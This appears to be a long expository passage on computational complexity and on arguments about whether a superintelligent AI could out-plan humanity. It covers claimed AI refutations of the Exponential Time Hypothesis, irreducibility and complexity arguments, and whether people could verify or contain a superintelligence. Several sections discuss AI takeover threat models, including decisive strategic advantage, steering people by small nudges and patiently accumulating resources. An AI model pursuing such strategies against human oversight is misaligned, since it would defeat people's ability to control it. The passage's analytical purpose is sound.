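### Problems that are hard to approximate

For some problems, even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. In 3-SAT with three different variables in every clause, a random assignment satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on this, such as 87.6%, is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

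How hard it is to approximate the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem depends on which distances are allowed. If the distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. The proof uses the NP-complete question of whether a tour of all $n$ towns in a road network can use only existing roads. If existing roads have length 1 and missing roads have length more than $100n$, for example, then finding a tour within 100 times the shortest would answer that question. For straight-line distances on a map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found polynomial-time methods in the 1990s that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour.

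Håstad's theorem is also about the worst case, and solvers often satisfy nearly all the clauses of formulas from practice.

### Whether structure explains the difference

In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed one explanation for the success of SAT solvers. A formula may have a small set of variables, which they called a backdoor, such that once these have the right values, the rest of the formula is easy to solve. One formula for planning deliveries had 6,783 variables but a backdoor of 12, which has 4,096 possible settings to try. Other researchers found that the variables in industrial formulas tend to form clusters with few links between one cluster and another, perhaps because engineers build systems out of separate parts.

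These observations describe many easy formulas, but they do not reliably predict which ones will be easy. Finding a small backdoor can itself be hard. Researchers have also constructed formulas that have neat clusters but are still hard for solvers, because a small hard core inside one cluster is enough to make the whole formula hard.

Difficulty also depends on the method. The hotel-room question is hard to settle by resolution but easy by counting, and random equations modulo 2 are hard for many kinds of search but easy to solve by Gaussian elimination. A formula that seems too hard to solve may only need a method that nobody has tried.

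An average-case theory would need the distribution of real problems, which no one knows. Even if real inputs are simple in some sense, they need not be easy. In 1992, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi used Kolmogorov complexity to give inputs with short descriptions the highest probability, and proved that an algorithm's average running time is then as bad as its worst case, up to a constant factor. This happens because the worst input has a short description, namely "the input of length $n$ on which this algorithm is slowest".

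Selection probably explains part of the difference. Engineers design circuits they can understand, evolution keeps proteins that fold, and people stop using solvers on the kinds of problems that the solvers always fail to solve. Cipher designers select for hard problems instead, discarding any design in which someone finds a usable pattern.

### The claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

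Theorists can also be wrong about the worst case. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One is OpenAI's manuscript *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, dated 25 October 2026, and the other is the Anthropic paper described in the first section, dated a day later.

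*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis exactly. There is a constant $c > 0$ such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$ multiplied by a power of the formula's length. To refute it, one must show that for every $c$, however small, some algorithm is that fast. Both companies claim an algorithm whose running time is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

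The best earlier methods took about $1.307^n$ steps, or $2^{0.386n}$. In the new bound, the coefficient of $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Even if the constant hidden by the $O$ were 1, that coefficient would not fall below 0.386 until $n$ reached about $2^{560}$.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into $K$ large tables, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. It then sums a product of table entries over all possible strings, merging groups of tables in levels. Each extra level squares the number of tables and multiplies the running time's exponent per shared bit by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. Reaching $K$ tables therefore takes about $\log_2 \log_2 K$ levels, which together divide the exponent per bit by about $\sqrt{\log_2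 K}$.

Majdoddin estimates that, even after his improvements, the proved bound for general 3-SAT beats the best earlier methods only above about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. For formulas with one clause per variable, the figure is about $2^{420}$, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He also argues that no algorithm of the same general design could help with general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. His paper is a preprint written with Anthropic's models, so its exact figures need checking. However, he reports that two other researchers' calculations also gave astronomical sizes.

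### How complexity theorists responded

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Popular AI points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, agreed to examine the work with Ryan Williams, who has long doubted the hypothesis. Enter.co reports that they asked for all the raw data and warned that their involvement did not certify the proof.

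In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred the proof to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

Many theorists accepted the refutation before the review was complete. On 28 October, Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, although he had not verified the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler versions of the argument. In November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treated the refutation as established in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still called it a claim. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that the verdict was pending, and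 the reviewers do not appear to have published one since. On 28 November, the consultant John D. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The hypothesis is very probably false. Two companies have published proofs with computer-checked versions, and specialists have rewritten the argument in simpler forms, but no result from the formal outside review is public.

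### What a refutation changes

P versus NP remains open, and the speed-up does not extend to all NP problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A natural translation has one variable for each pairing of a town with a position in the tour, so 60 towns need 3,600 variables. An algorithm that took $2^{N/10}$ steps for $N$ variables would then need $2^{360}$ steps, whereas Bellman's method needs about $2^{72}$.

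*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* lists problems that would benefit, such as finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. Problems whose solution must be connected may not benefit, because the usual way to express connectivity takes about $n \log n$ variables, and the extra logarithmic factor cancels the saving.

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that existing encryption is not directly at risk. The main damage is to theory, since hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems need exponential time. Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. Fortnow points out that the conclusions of such papers may still be true, although this argument no longer supports them.

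Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that SAT on formulas of length $L$ can't be solved in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because dividing the exponent by roughly $\sqrt{\log n}$ saves less than any fixed power of $n$. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, the later hypothesis ruled out an exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, while Stearns and Hunt's rules out an exponent of $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, which is almost the same. Their hypothesis also implies that distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which some fixed share of clauses must fail takes nearly exponential time.

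The 1990 hypothesis cannot separate problems that need about $2^n$ steps from those that need $2^{n \log n}$. It could also be false, and Brunner and colleagues suggest weaker hypotheses to use if it is. A proof that P = NP would require an exponent proportional to $\log L$.

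## The argument from irreducibility against a superintelligent planner

A program that solves enormous puzzles could still plan badly if nobody can foresee how a war, a market or an election will turn out. Several writers have suggested that this would make a superintelligence much less powerful than people fear. Combined, their reasons form an argument with three premises:

1. The processes that decide strategic outcomes, such as wars, markets and politics, are computationally irreducible.
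2. No intelligence can predict an irreducible process faster than the process runs.
3. Decisive strategic success requires such predictions.

If all three are true, superintelligence gives no decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped this debate, calls an advantage decisive if it is large enough for complete world domination.

The argument applies to future AI as much as to present-day AI, because no model can find a shortcut that doesn't exist. In this it differs from claims that machines can't do some particular task, which may turn out to be false when next year's model is released. And if Wolfram is right that almost all complicated processes are computations of equal sophistication, a society of ordinary people is as sophisticated as any machine used to predict it.

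### Who holds which premise

No one appears to defend all three premises. Wolfram comes close to accepting the first two, since his principle implies that societies are irreducible unless they are obviously simple. In November 2024 he discussed AI for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. The programme notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) list irreducibility as a limit on intelligence among the first topics, and again under probabilistic prediction. According to *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, Wolfram said that he was long used to facing computers smarter than himself and that he considered the universe smarter than himself too.

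Machine Learning Street Talk reports that Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. He did not use irreducibility to dismiss the danger. His doubt was about the goals such systems would have, while the argument above is about what they could achieve.

In a 2026 question-and-answer session, Wolfram restated the second premise while discussing whether simulations could replace laboratory experiments. He said that even someone who knows the laws governing a system has to follow each step to work out what it does, and that doing this on a computer can be "hopelessly inefficient compared to just doing it in real life".

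Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, applies a similar idea to superintelligence. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira, a critic of Casado, plays a recording of him saying, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Shapira understands him to mean that a superhuman engineer is impossible because simulating even pieces of the universe is too hard.

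Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, come closest to stating the third premise. They argue that chaos severely limits some predictions, even for a mind with unlimited computing power, and that without better predictions to plan with, "intelligence becomes much less useful". Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the broader claim that more computing power should help greatly with chess, coding and proofs, but bring diminishing returns with people, markets and ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where crime is likely, but no system could predict who will commit which crime and when.

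### Whether strategic processes are irreducible

Nobody has proved that any social or strategic process is irreducible, or even that rule 30 is. The formal definition requires an exact rule, an exact starting state and a running time that can grow without limit. Nobody can specify these for a war, so it isn't clear what a proof that a war is irreducible would be about.

Heninger and Johnson's evidence concerns chaos, which can occur even in a process that has an excellent shortcut. A defender of the argument could replace "irreducible" with "unpredictable" and keep the rest, but would then have to show that the systems that matter are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson admit that this is hard to show for messy real systems. They report that single neurons and small networks behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. It is still unknown whether the brain as a whole amplifies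 atomic-scale uncertainty into differences in behaviour, though they think some important aspects of human behaviour are likely to be inherently unpredictable.

Strategists also rarely need the details. They want to know who will win an election, not how each person will vote, and an overall outcome can be predictable even when its details are not. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's chess moves can still be confident that Kasparov will beat a weaker player. Kasparov's skill makes the result predictable even though it also makes his individual moves hard to predict.

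Heninger and Johnson reply that even a system's statistics can be unpredictable. In some chaotic systems, the statistics change unpredictably over time. Other systems can settle into several quite different patterns, depending on small differences at the start. A political crisis might behave like the second kind if it could end in either a lasting peace or a long civil war. But unpredictability has to be shown for each quantity separately, so this reply supports only the claim that some strategic outcomes are unpredictable.

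### Exact states and probabilities

Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the exact state of a process but still allows good probabilistic forecasts. The centre column of rule 30 may be irreducible, but if it continues to resemble coin tosses, anyone can predict without running the rule that a stretch of 1,000 cells will contain between 450 and 550 black ones more than 99% of the time.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. They say that some patterns remain even in more complicated chaos, and that a superintelligence might notice ones people have missed.

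Casado's remark is literally correct, since no computer inside the universe could hold a complete copy of it. But engineers design aircraft without simulating every molecule of air, and Wolfram himself says that in some areas simulations are slowly becoming good enough to replace physical experiments. Shapira objects that Casado should think about AI in terms of intelligence rather than simulation. Shapira defines intelligence as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in exponentially large spaces of possibilities, and simulation is only one way to find such a target. AlphaFold 2, for instance, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds.

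Where no model is good enough, a planner has to experiment, and experiments take time. If a drug trial must follow patients for two years, a superintelligence has to wait two years too, and running a thousand trials at once does not shorten the wait. This limits how quickly a superintelligence could develop some technologies, but it does not protect human rivals, who have to wait just as long.

Probabilities are less useful for long plans. If a plan has 20 stages and each has an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan works only about 12% of the time. But this assumes the planner cannot react to failures. If it can notice a failure and try a second method with the same independent chance, each stage's chance of success rises to 99% and the whole plan's to about 82%.

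### Steering instead of predicting

LessWrong forum readers replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that intelligence is about acting on the world, not just predicting it. People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by finding ways to manage whatever comes. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the chaotic parts of the table. Another reader suggested that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

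Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. The earlier example doubles a number at each step and drops any whole-number part. A number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3 for ever, but any error doubles at each step. A forecaster who measures the starting number to within 0.001 loses track of it after about ten steps. A controller with the same instrument can measure the number after every step and nudge it back towards its target. Each nudge leaves an error of at most 0.001, which grows to at most 0.002 by the next measurement. The controller can therefore keep the number within 0.002 of its target indefinitely, using nudges no larger than 0.003. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control many chaotic systems in a similar way.

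The defenders' best answer is that steering requires constant contact. If the controller stops, the number escapes within about ten steps. One of the LessWrong readers suggested that if the human mind is chaotic enough, a few weeks alone in the countryside might free someone from a machine's influence. Heninger and Johnson likewise expect unpredictable people to be harder to control precisely over a long period. But fraudsters and advertisers manipulate people without precise control. A fraudster who writes to a million people needs only a few of them to reply, no matter which ones.

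The same reader pointed out that other people also intervene, and that opponents who watch events more closely can cancel out a planner's small interventions even if they are less intelligent. They can also make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on random numbers. Game theory partly supports the case for randomising, which protected Ruth however clever Colin was. But if the payoffs favoured her opponent, the best result she could guarantee might be a heavy loss. Randomising stops a rival from exploiting a player's habits, but it doesn't make up for having fewer weapons or less money.

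A planner also doesn't need to predict well in absolute terms, only better than its rivals. A trader who is right 51% of the time gains little from that edge on a single even-money bet, but over 10,000 independent bets will come out ahead about 98% of the time. Defenders of the irreducibility argument can reply that a war is more like the single bet. Small advantages add up only over many rounds, and some decisive events happen once and cannot be undone. This is a good reason to doubt that a slightly better forecaster could take over the world in one attempt. It is a weaker reason to expect safety over many years, because a patient planner could gather resources through small, repeated gains and take large risks only when the odds were very good.

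An advantage also doesn't have to come from prediction. A LessWrong reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. It would face the same limits on weather forecasting as everyone else but could still do vastly more than humanity. So even if the first two premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if forecasting were the only thing that mattered.

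### Prediction and self-improvement

A limit on prediction could also stop a superintelligence from emerging. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would have a decisive advantage, so his position only partly supports the irreducibility argument. He disputes that a system could become so intelligent just by rewriting itself.

Benthall starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent improving it divided by the difficulty of improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year.

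Benthall then considers how an AI could predict better. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, or faster up to the limits of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve the assumptions it holds before seeing any data, because it would need data to know which ones to change. And it can't obtain new data by thinking alone. He concludes that worries about AI should focus more on who controls data and storage, though he says his argument is not decisive.

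His limits are real, but nothing in the model shows that existing systems are close to them. AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than its competitors, which could use the same public databases, and this suggests that better use of existing data can make a large difference. The owners of a system that does valuable work would probably also give it more hardware and data.

### Whether people could check a superintelligence

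If minds are hard to predict, people will also find it hard to predict a superintelligence. This is a more serious problem for the people than for the machine, because a planner can do well with favourable odds, while an overseer who wants a guarantee of safety has to be right every time.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that no such guarantee is possible. They imagine a checker that takes any program and its input, and always correctly answers whether running the program would harm humans. To show that this checker cannot exist, they use it to solve the halting problem:

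1. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out some action that harms humans.
2. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops.
3. If the checker could always tell whether the new program is harmful, it could always tell whether T stops. No algorithm can do that.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, since it would have to deal with arbitrarily complex situations. From this they conclude that no one can compute in general whether letting it act is safe.

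The proof is correct, but it also applies to a web browser, which can run arbitrary programs too. It shows that no checker is right about every program, which leaves open whether a particular program can be shown to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people are right to feel confident using smartphones without a formal guarantee that no app will start a nuclear war. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

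Busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping for their number of states, illustrate how hard it can be to prove whether a program stops. In 2016, nobody had proved whether about 40 of the machines with five working states stop. In 2024, an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. A question can therefore be undecidable in general and still have a provable answer for every machine on a finite list. But some six-state machines remain unsolved, so the difficulty rises quickly as states are added.

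An overseer does not have to judge every possible program, because people could build only systems they can check and refuse to run anything without a proof of safety. This policy would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if the proofs were sound and covered every relevant harm. The theorem does not rule out such a policy. It seems stronger than it is because Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if the overseer blocks every harmful action and allows all others.

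They considered this reply and rejected it, arguing that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. One restricted enough to verify could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

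Writing a program in a powerful language doesn't by itself prevent anyone from verifying it, because a proof only has to cover that one program. In 2009 researchers completed a proof that seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification says. They did this by designing the code and the proof together. Modern AI systems are much harder to verify because training, not a programmer, sets their billions of numerical parameters. The seL4 team also had an exact specification to check the code against. Nobody has written one for "does not harm humans", though Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that one exists.

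## The argument from computational complexity against a superintelligent planner

Another argument against a superintelligent planner starts from computationally hard problems rather than unpredictable processes. If the tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, a machine with vastly more computing power than people might still solve only slightly larger instances than people can.

### Naam's and Myhrvold's versions

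The science fiction writer Ramez Naam made this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He was answering Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that a machine smarter than people would build a still smarter one in less time, and so on until progress became almost instantaneous. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam replies that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, when chemists began simulating molecules, but exact simulation is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size.

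Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is equally hard. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could build one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next step would add only 19%, and the series would level off at twice the intelligence of the first AI. He adds that companies are already superhuman entities trying to improve themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which help to design the next ones, yet each doubling still takes about as long as the last. Naam accepts that digital minds are possible and would be "a big deal", but he denies that they would improve themselves explosively.

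In 2018 Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied a similar idea to jobs. He wrote in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI* that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can extend what computers can solve needn't worry about running out of work, at least for now. But a problem that is hard for every algorithm is hard for people too, so its difficulty doesn't guarantee them the work. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, points out that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of superhuman play, are hard in the same sense. In September 2026 Naam wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was also becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics.

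### What Naam's figures assume

Naam does not give a formula for his percentages, but a simple one produces them. Suppose that building a mind of intelligence $I$ from scratch takes $I^2$ units of work, and that a designer of intelligence $I$ does $4I$ units in the time available. Each generation then satisfies

$$I_{\text{new}}^2 = 4\,I_{\text{old}}.$$

A team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2. That AI builds one of intelligence 2.83 (41% higher), which builds one of intelligence 3.36 (19% higher). The series approaches 4 because a mind of intelligence 4 can build its equal but nothing smarter.

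The ceiling also assumes that each generation starts from scratch and that computing power stays the same. If designers instead keep the existing design and do only the extra work, the levels are 2, 3.46, 5.09 and 6.80, and they keep rising by nearly 2 per generation without limit. If every generation starts from scratch but has twice the computing power of the one before, the levels are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Quadratic difficulty therefore does not prevent growth by itself. Exponential difficulty is a more serious obstacle, because if the work doubled with each extra unit of intelligence, doubling the computing power would add only one unit.

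Gwern also objects that the argument assumes fixed resources. He quotes Naam's second post, where Naam admits that his calculations leave out hardware that arrives over time. In an earlier version of the first post, the AI designed a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and Gwern replied that the AI could do better by copying itself. The updated wording avoids this objection.

Nobody knows how steeply the difficulty rises. Naam takes the quadratic figure from chemistry by analogy. His second post defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so the answer depends on how AI research works, and theorems about NP-hard problems don't settle it. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy supports Naam. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it "very plausible" that designing machines brings diminishing returns like those in chess.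 The post gives the example of intelligence that grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which would rise only slightly faster than a straight line.

Predictions of explosive self-improvement also need evidence, and Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagrees with Naam's conclusion but compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows well.

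In his 2026 essay, Naam relied more on measurements. He estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the company's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. By contrast, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a guess by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. The data behind that guess are not public. Both estimates could be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal without the process becoming self-sustaining.

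### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern widens the argument from self-improvement to almost everything an AI might do. Its main premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or otherwise very difficult.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
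5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term effects.

It would follow that any one AI makes little difference in the long run and, with a further step, that all AIs together make little difference. Gwern considers the reasoning valid but thinks each premise is questionable or false.

This version is easier to rebut than Naam's, which is mainly about one task, designing a better AI. Delivery companies' ability to plan good routes does not show that an AI could easily do that.

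### Whether the important tasks are hard

The first two premises treat a task as if it were the hardest problem of its kind. The success of SAT solvers and route planners shows how misleading this can be, but people can also avoid a limit that applies to every input. Sorting a million items only by comparing pairs provably takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are six-digit numbers, a computer can distribute them by their last digit, then by the one before it, and so on, finishing after six passes without comparing any two numbers.

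People can also change the task. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself.

The premises are more plausible when nobody can change the task and only an exact answer will do. Few planning tasks meet both conditions, but breaking a cipher does, because designers build ciphers that way.

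### How much further more computing reaches

The third premise depends on how quickly running time grows. The table shows what a million times more computing power adds for someone who can already solve problems of size 100.

| Running time grows as | Largest size with a million times more computing |
|---|---|
| $n$ | 100,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 100,000 |
| $n^3$ | 10,000 |
| $1.307^n$ | about 152 |
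| $2^n$ | about 120 |

The premise that extra computing helps a planner only a little holds if solving time doubles with each added variable, because a million times more computing then adds only about 20 variables. It fails badly if time grows as the cube of the problem's size, because the same increase allows problems 100 times larger.

Even for exponential tasks, the premise assumes that everyone uses the same method. With about $4 \times 10^{21}$ steps, a planner that tries every order can find the shortest delivery round for 22 towns. A million times more computing would raise that to 26. Bellman's method handles 60 towns with the original number of steps, and the methods used in modern solvers have handled tens of thousands. A planner that finds better methods can therefore be much further ahead than one that only has faster hardware.

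Complexity theorems apply equally to people and machines, so they don't determine which would win a conflict. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without a fast method for every NP problem. They would only need to outthink us, using rules of thumb that are flawed but less flawed than the ones evolution gave us.

The theorems rule out a machine that can solve everything. Genewein and colleagues agree that progress far beyond human level would not make AI omnipotent, and they see no guarantee that it could cure ageing or restore the climate. But a planner could be far more capable than people without being omnipotent, and the theorems might not rule out anything it needs.

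### What a small gain is worth

For the fourth premise, Gwern uses chess ratings. A rating advantage of $d$ points predicts an average score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak was about 2882. The formula gives Komodo 0.94 points per game. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, which makes the chance of winning a five-game match about 99.8%.

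This ignores draws. Komodo could also average 0.94 by winning 88 games in 100 and drawing the other 12. It would then never lose a game, and it would fail to win a five-game match only if every game were a draw, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Draws can therefore make the stronger side more certain to win a match. But they favour the weaker side when it can force one every time, as a careful adult can at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligence.

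Small gains can matter a great deal in business too. A delivery company with $1 billion in revenue and $30 million in profit has $970 million in costs. If better planning cuts those costs by 2%, its profit rises by about $19 million, or nearly two thirds, until its rivals catch up.

The best evidence for the fourth premise concerns resources and time, not complexity classes. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times) that the Los Alamos laboratory accounted for only 4% of the cost of the project that built the first atomic bombs, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. He expects intelligence to be most valuable where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, and less valuable where experiments on living systems take years. If thinking takes up a tenth of a project's time,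 making it instantaneous shortens the project by only a tenth. But a better idea can also reduce the rest of the work. In another of Mukunda's examples, the Wright brothers learned to fly before a rival with far more money and an engine four times as powerful.

Everyday life has also changed less than many people expected. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* points out that AI now solves famous mathematical problems, yet trends in employment and productivity have not changed dramatically. Some writers blame bottlenecks such as regulation, and others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns. Both explanations support the fourth premise for now, but neither shows how long the effect will last.

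The fifth premise leaves out compounding. Gwern points out that small advantages can accumulate, by an amount that depends on their size. If most investors earn 6% a year, one who earns 7% is about 60% richer after 50 years, and one who earns 11% is ten times as rich. Gwern also compares human and cat brains. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons, and each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, but humans have changed the planet far more than cats have. The comparison is imperfect because much of that difference comes from knowledge accumulated over generations, though an AI trained on human writing starts with a lot of that knowledge.

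The argument's final step, from one AI to all of them, is its weakest. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. If a problem's running time doubles with each added variable, that increase would allow only about 33 more variables. But it could also allow ten billion copies of an AI system to run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people on Earth. They could do an enormous amount of ordinary work without solving any harder problems. This projection assumes that the trend continues, which Genewein and colleagues treat as uncertain.

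### Four tasks compared

How much complexity limits a planner depends on the task and on whether a nearly right answer is useful.

| Task | Main obstacle | Value of a partial or nearly right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a sound cipher | each extra bit doubles the number of keys | almost none |
| Finding flaws in software | no method finds every flaw in every program | high, because one flaw may be enough |
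| Simulating a new material | exact calculation is exponential in the number of electrons | often high, but the error is hard to know beforehand |
| Forecasting a rival's decisions | missing information | often high |

#### Breaking a cipher

The third premise fits ciphers almost perfectly. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit out of 128 decrypts the message to gibberish, so an attacker cannot find the right key by gradually improving a wrong one. Adding 20 bits to the key cancels a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power. Lengthening the key from 128 to 256 bits makes AES only about 40% slower but multiplies the number of possible keys by more than $10^{38}$.

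Attackers therefore usually look for a way around the cipher, such as guessing a password. A random password of ten letters and digits is one of about $8 \times 10^{17}$, but people often choose names and dates, which are far easier to guess. If the password is the name of a childhood pet, an attacker cannot calculate it for certain from messages that never mention the pet, even with unlimited computing power. However, an attacker with a list of common pet names would have a good chance of guessing it if the system allows a few thousand tries.

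#### Finding flaws in software

No algorithm can detect every flaw in every program, but this limit mainly affects defenders, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and a search finds or misses each one independently. An attacker whose search has a 5% chance of finding each flaw will find at least one 99.4% of the time. A defender whose search has a 95% chance of finding each flaw will still miss at least one 99.4% of the time.

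Someone who finds a possible flaw can usually test it by running the program, which makes finding flaws well suited to AI. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that an AI system found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The system also drafted repairs, so defenders can benefit if they search first and install the repairs quickly. Undecidability gives little protection to the software people use now, because most of it was not built to be provably safe.

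#### Simulating a new material

In quantum mechanics, an exact description of a material has to cover every possible arrangement of its electrons. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, each electron can be at any of 1,000 points, so the description needs about $1{,}000^{28} = 10^{84}$ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A million times more memory would make room for only two more electrons.

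Physicists therefore use approximations. The most common approach, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of every possible arrangement of them. The computing time for a simple version grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate method called GW it grows roughly as the fourth power. If the simple method takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the simple method would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years. With a million times more computing power, the simple method would take about a minute and GW about a week.

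More computing does not remove the errors built into an approximation. The band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, helps determine the colour of an LED. The simple method can get the gap wrong by a factor of two. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev tested a refined form of the GW approximation, which was much more accurate but still off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

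A superintelligence might find a better approximation, as AlphaFold did for proteins, which Naam had listed among his hard problems. But AlphaFold learned from a large stock of measured structures, and measurements of new kinds of material may be scarce. A network trained instead on the results of approximate calculations also learns their errors. Nobody knows how accurate a fast method could become. Quantum computers might also help, because they can represent many electrons without writing out every arrangement.

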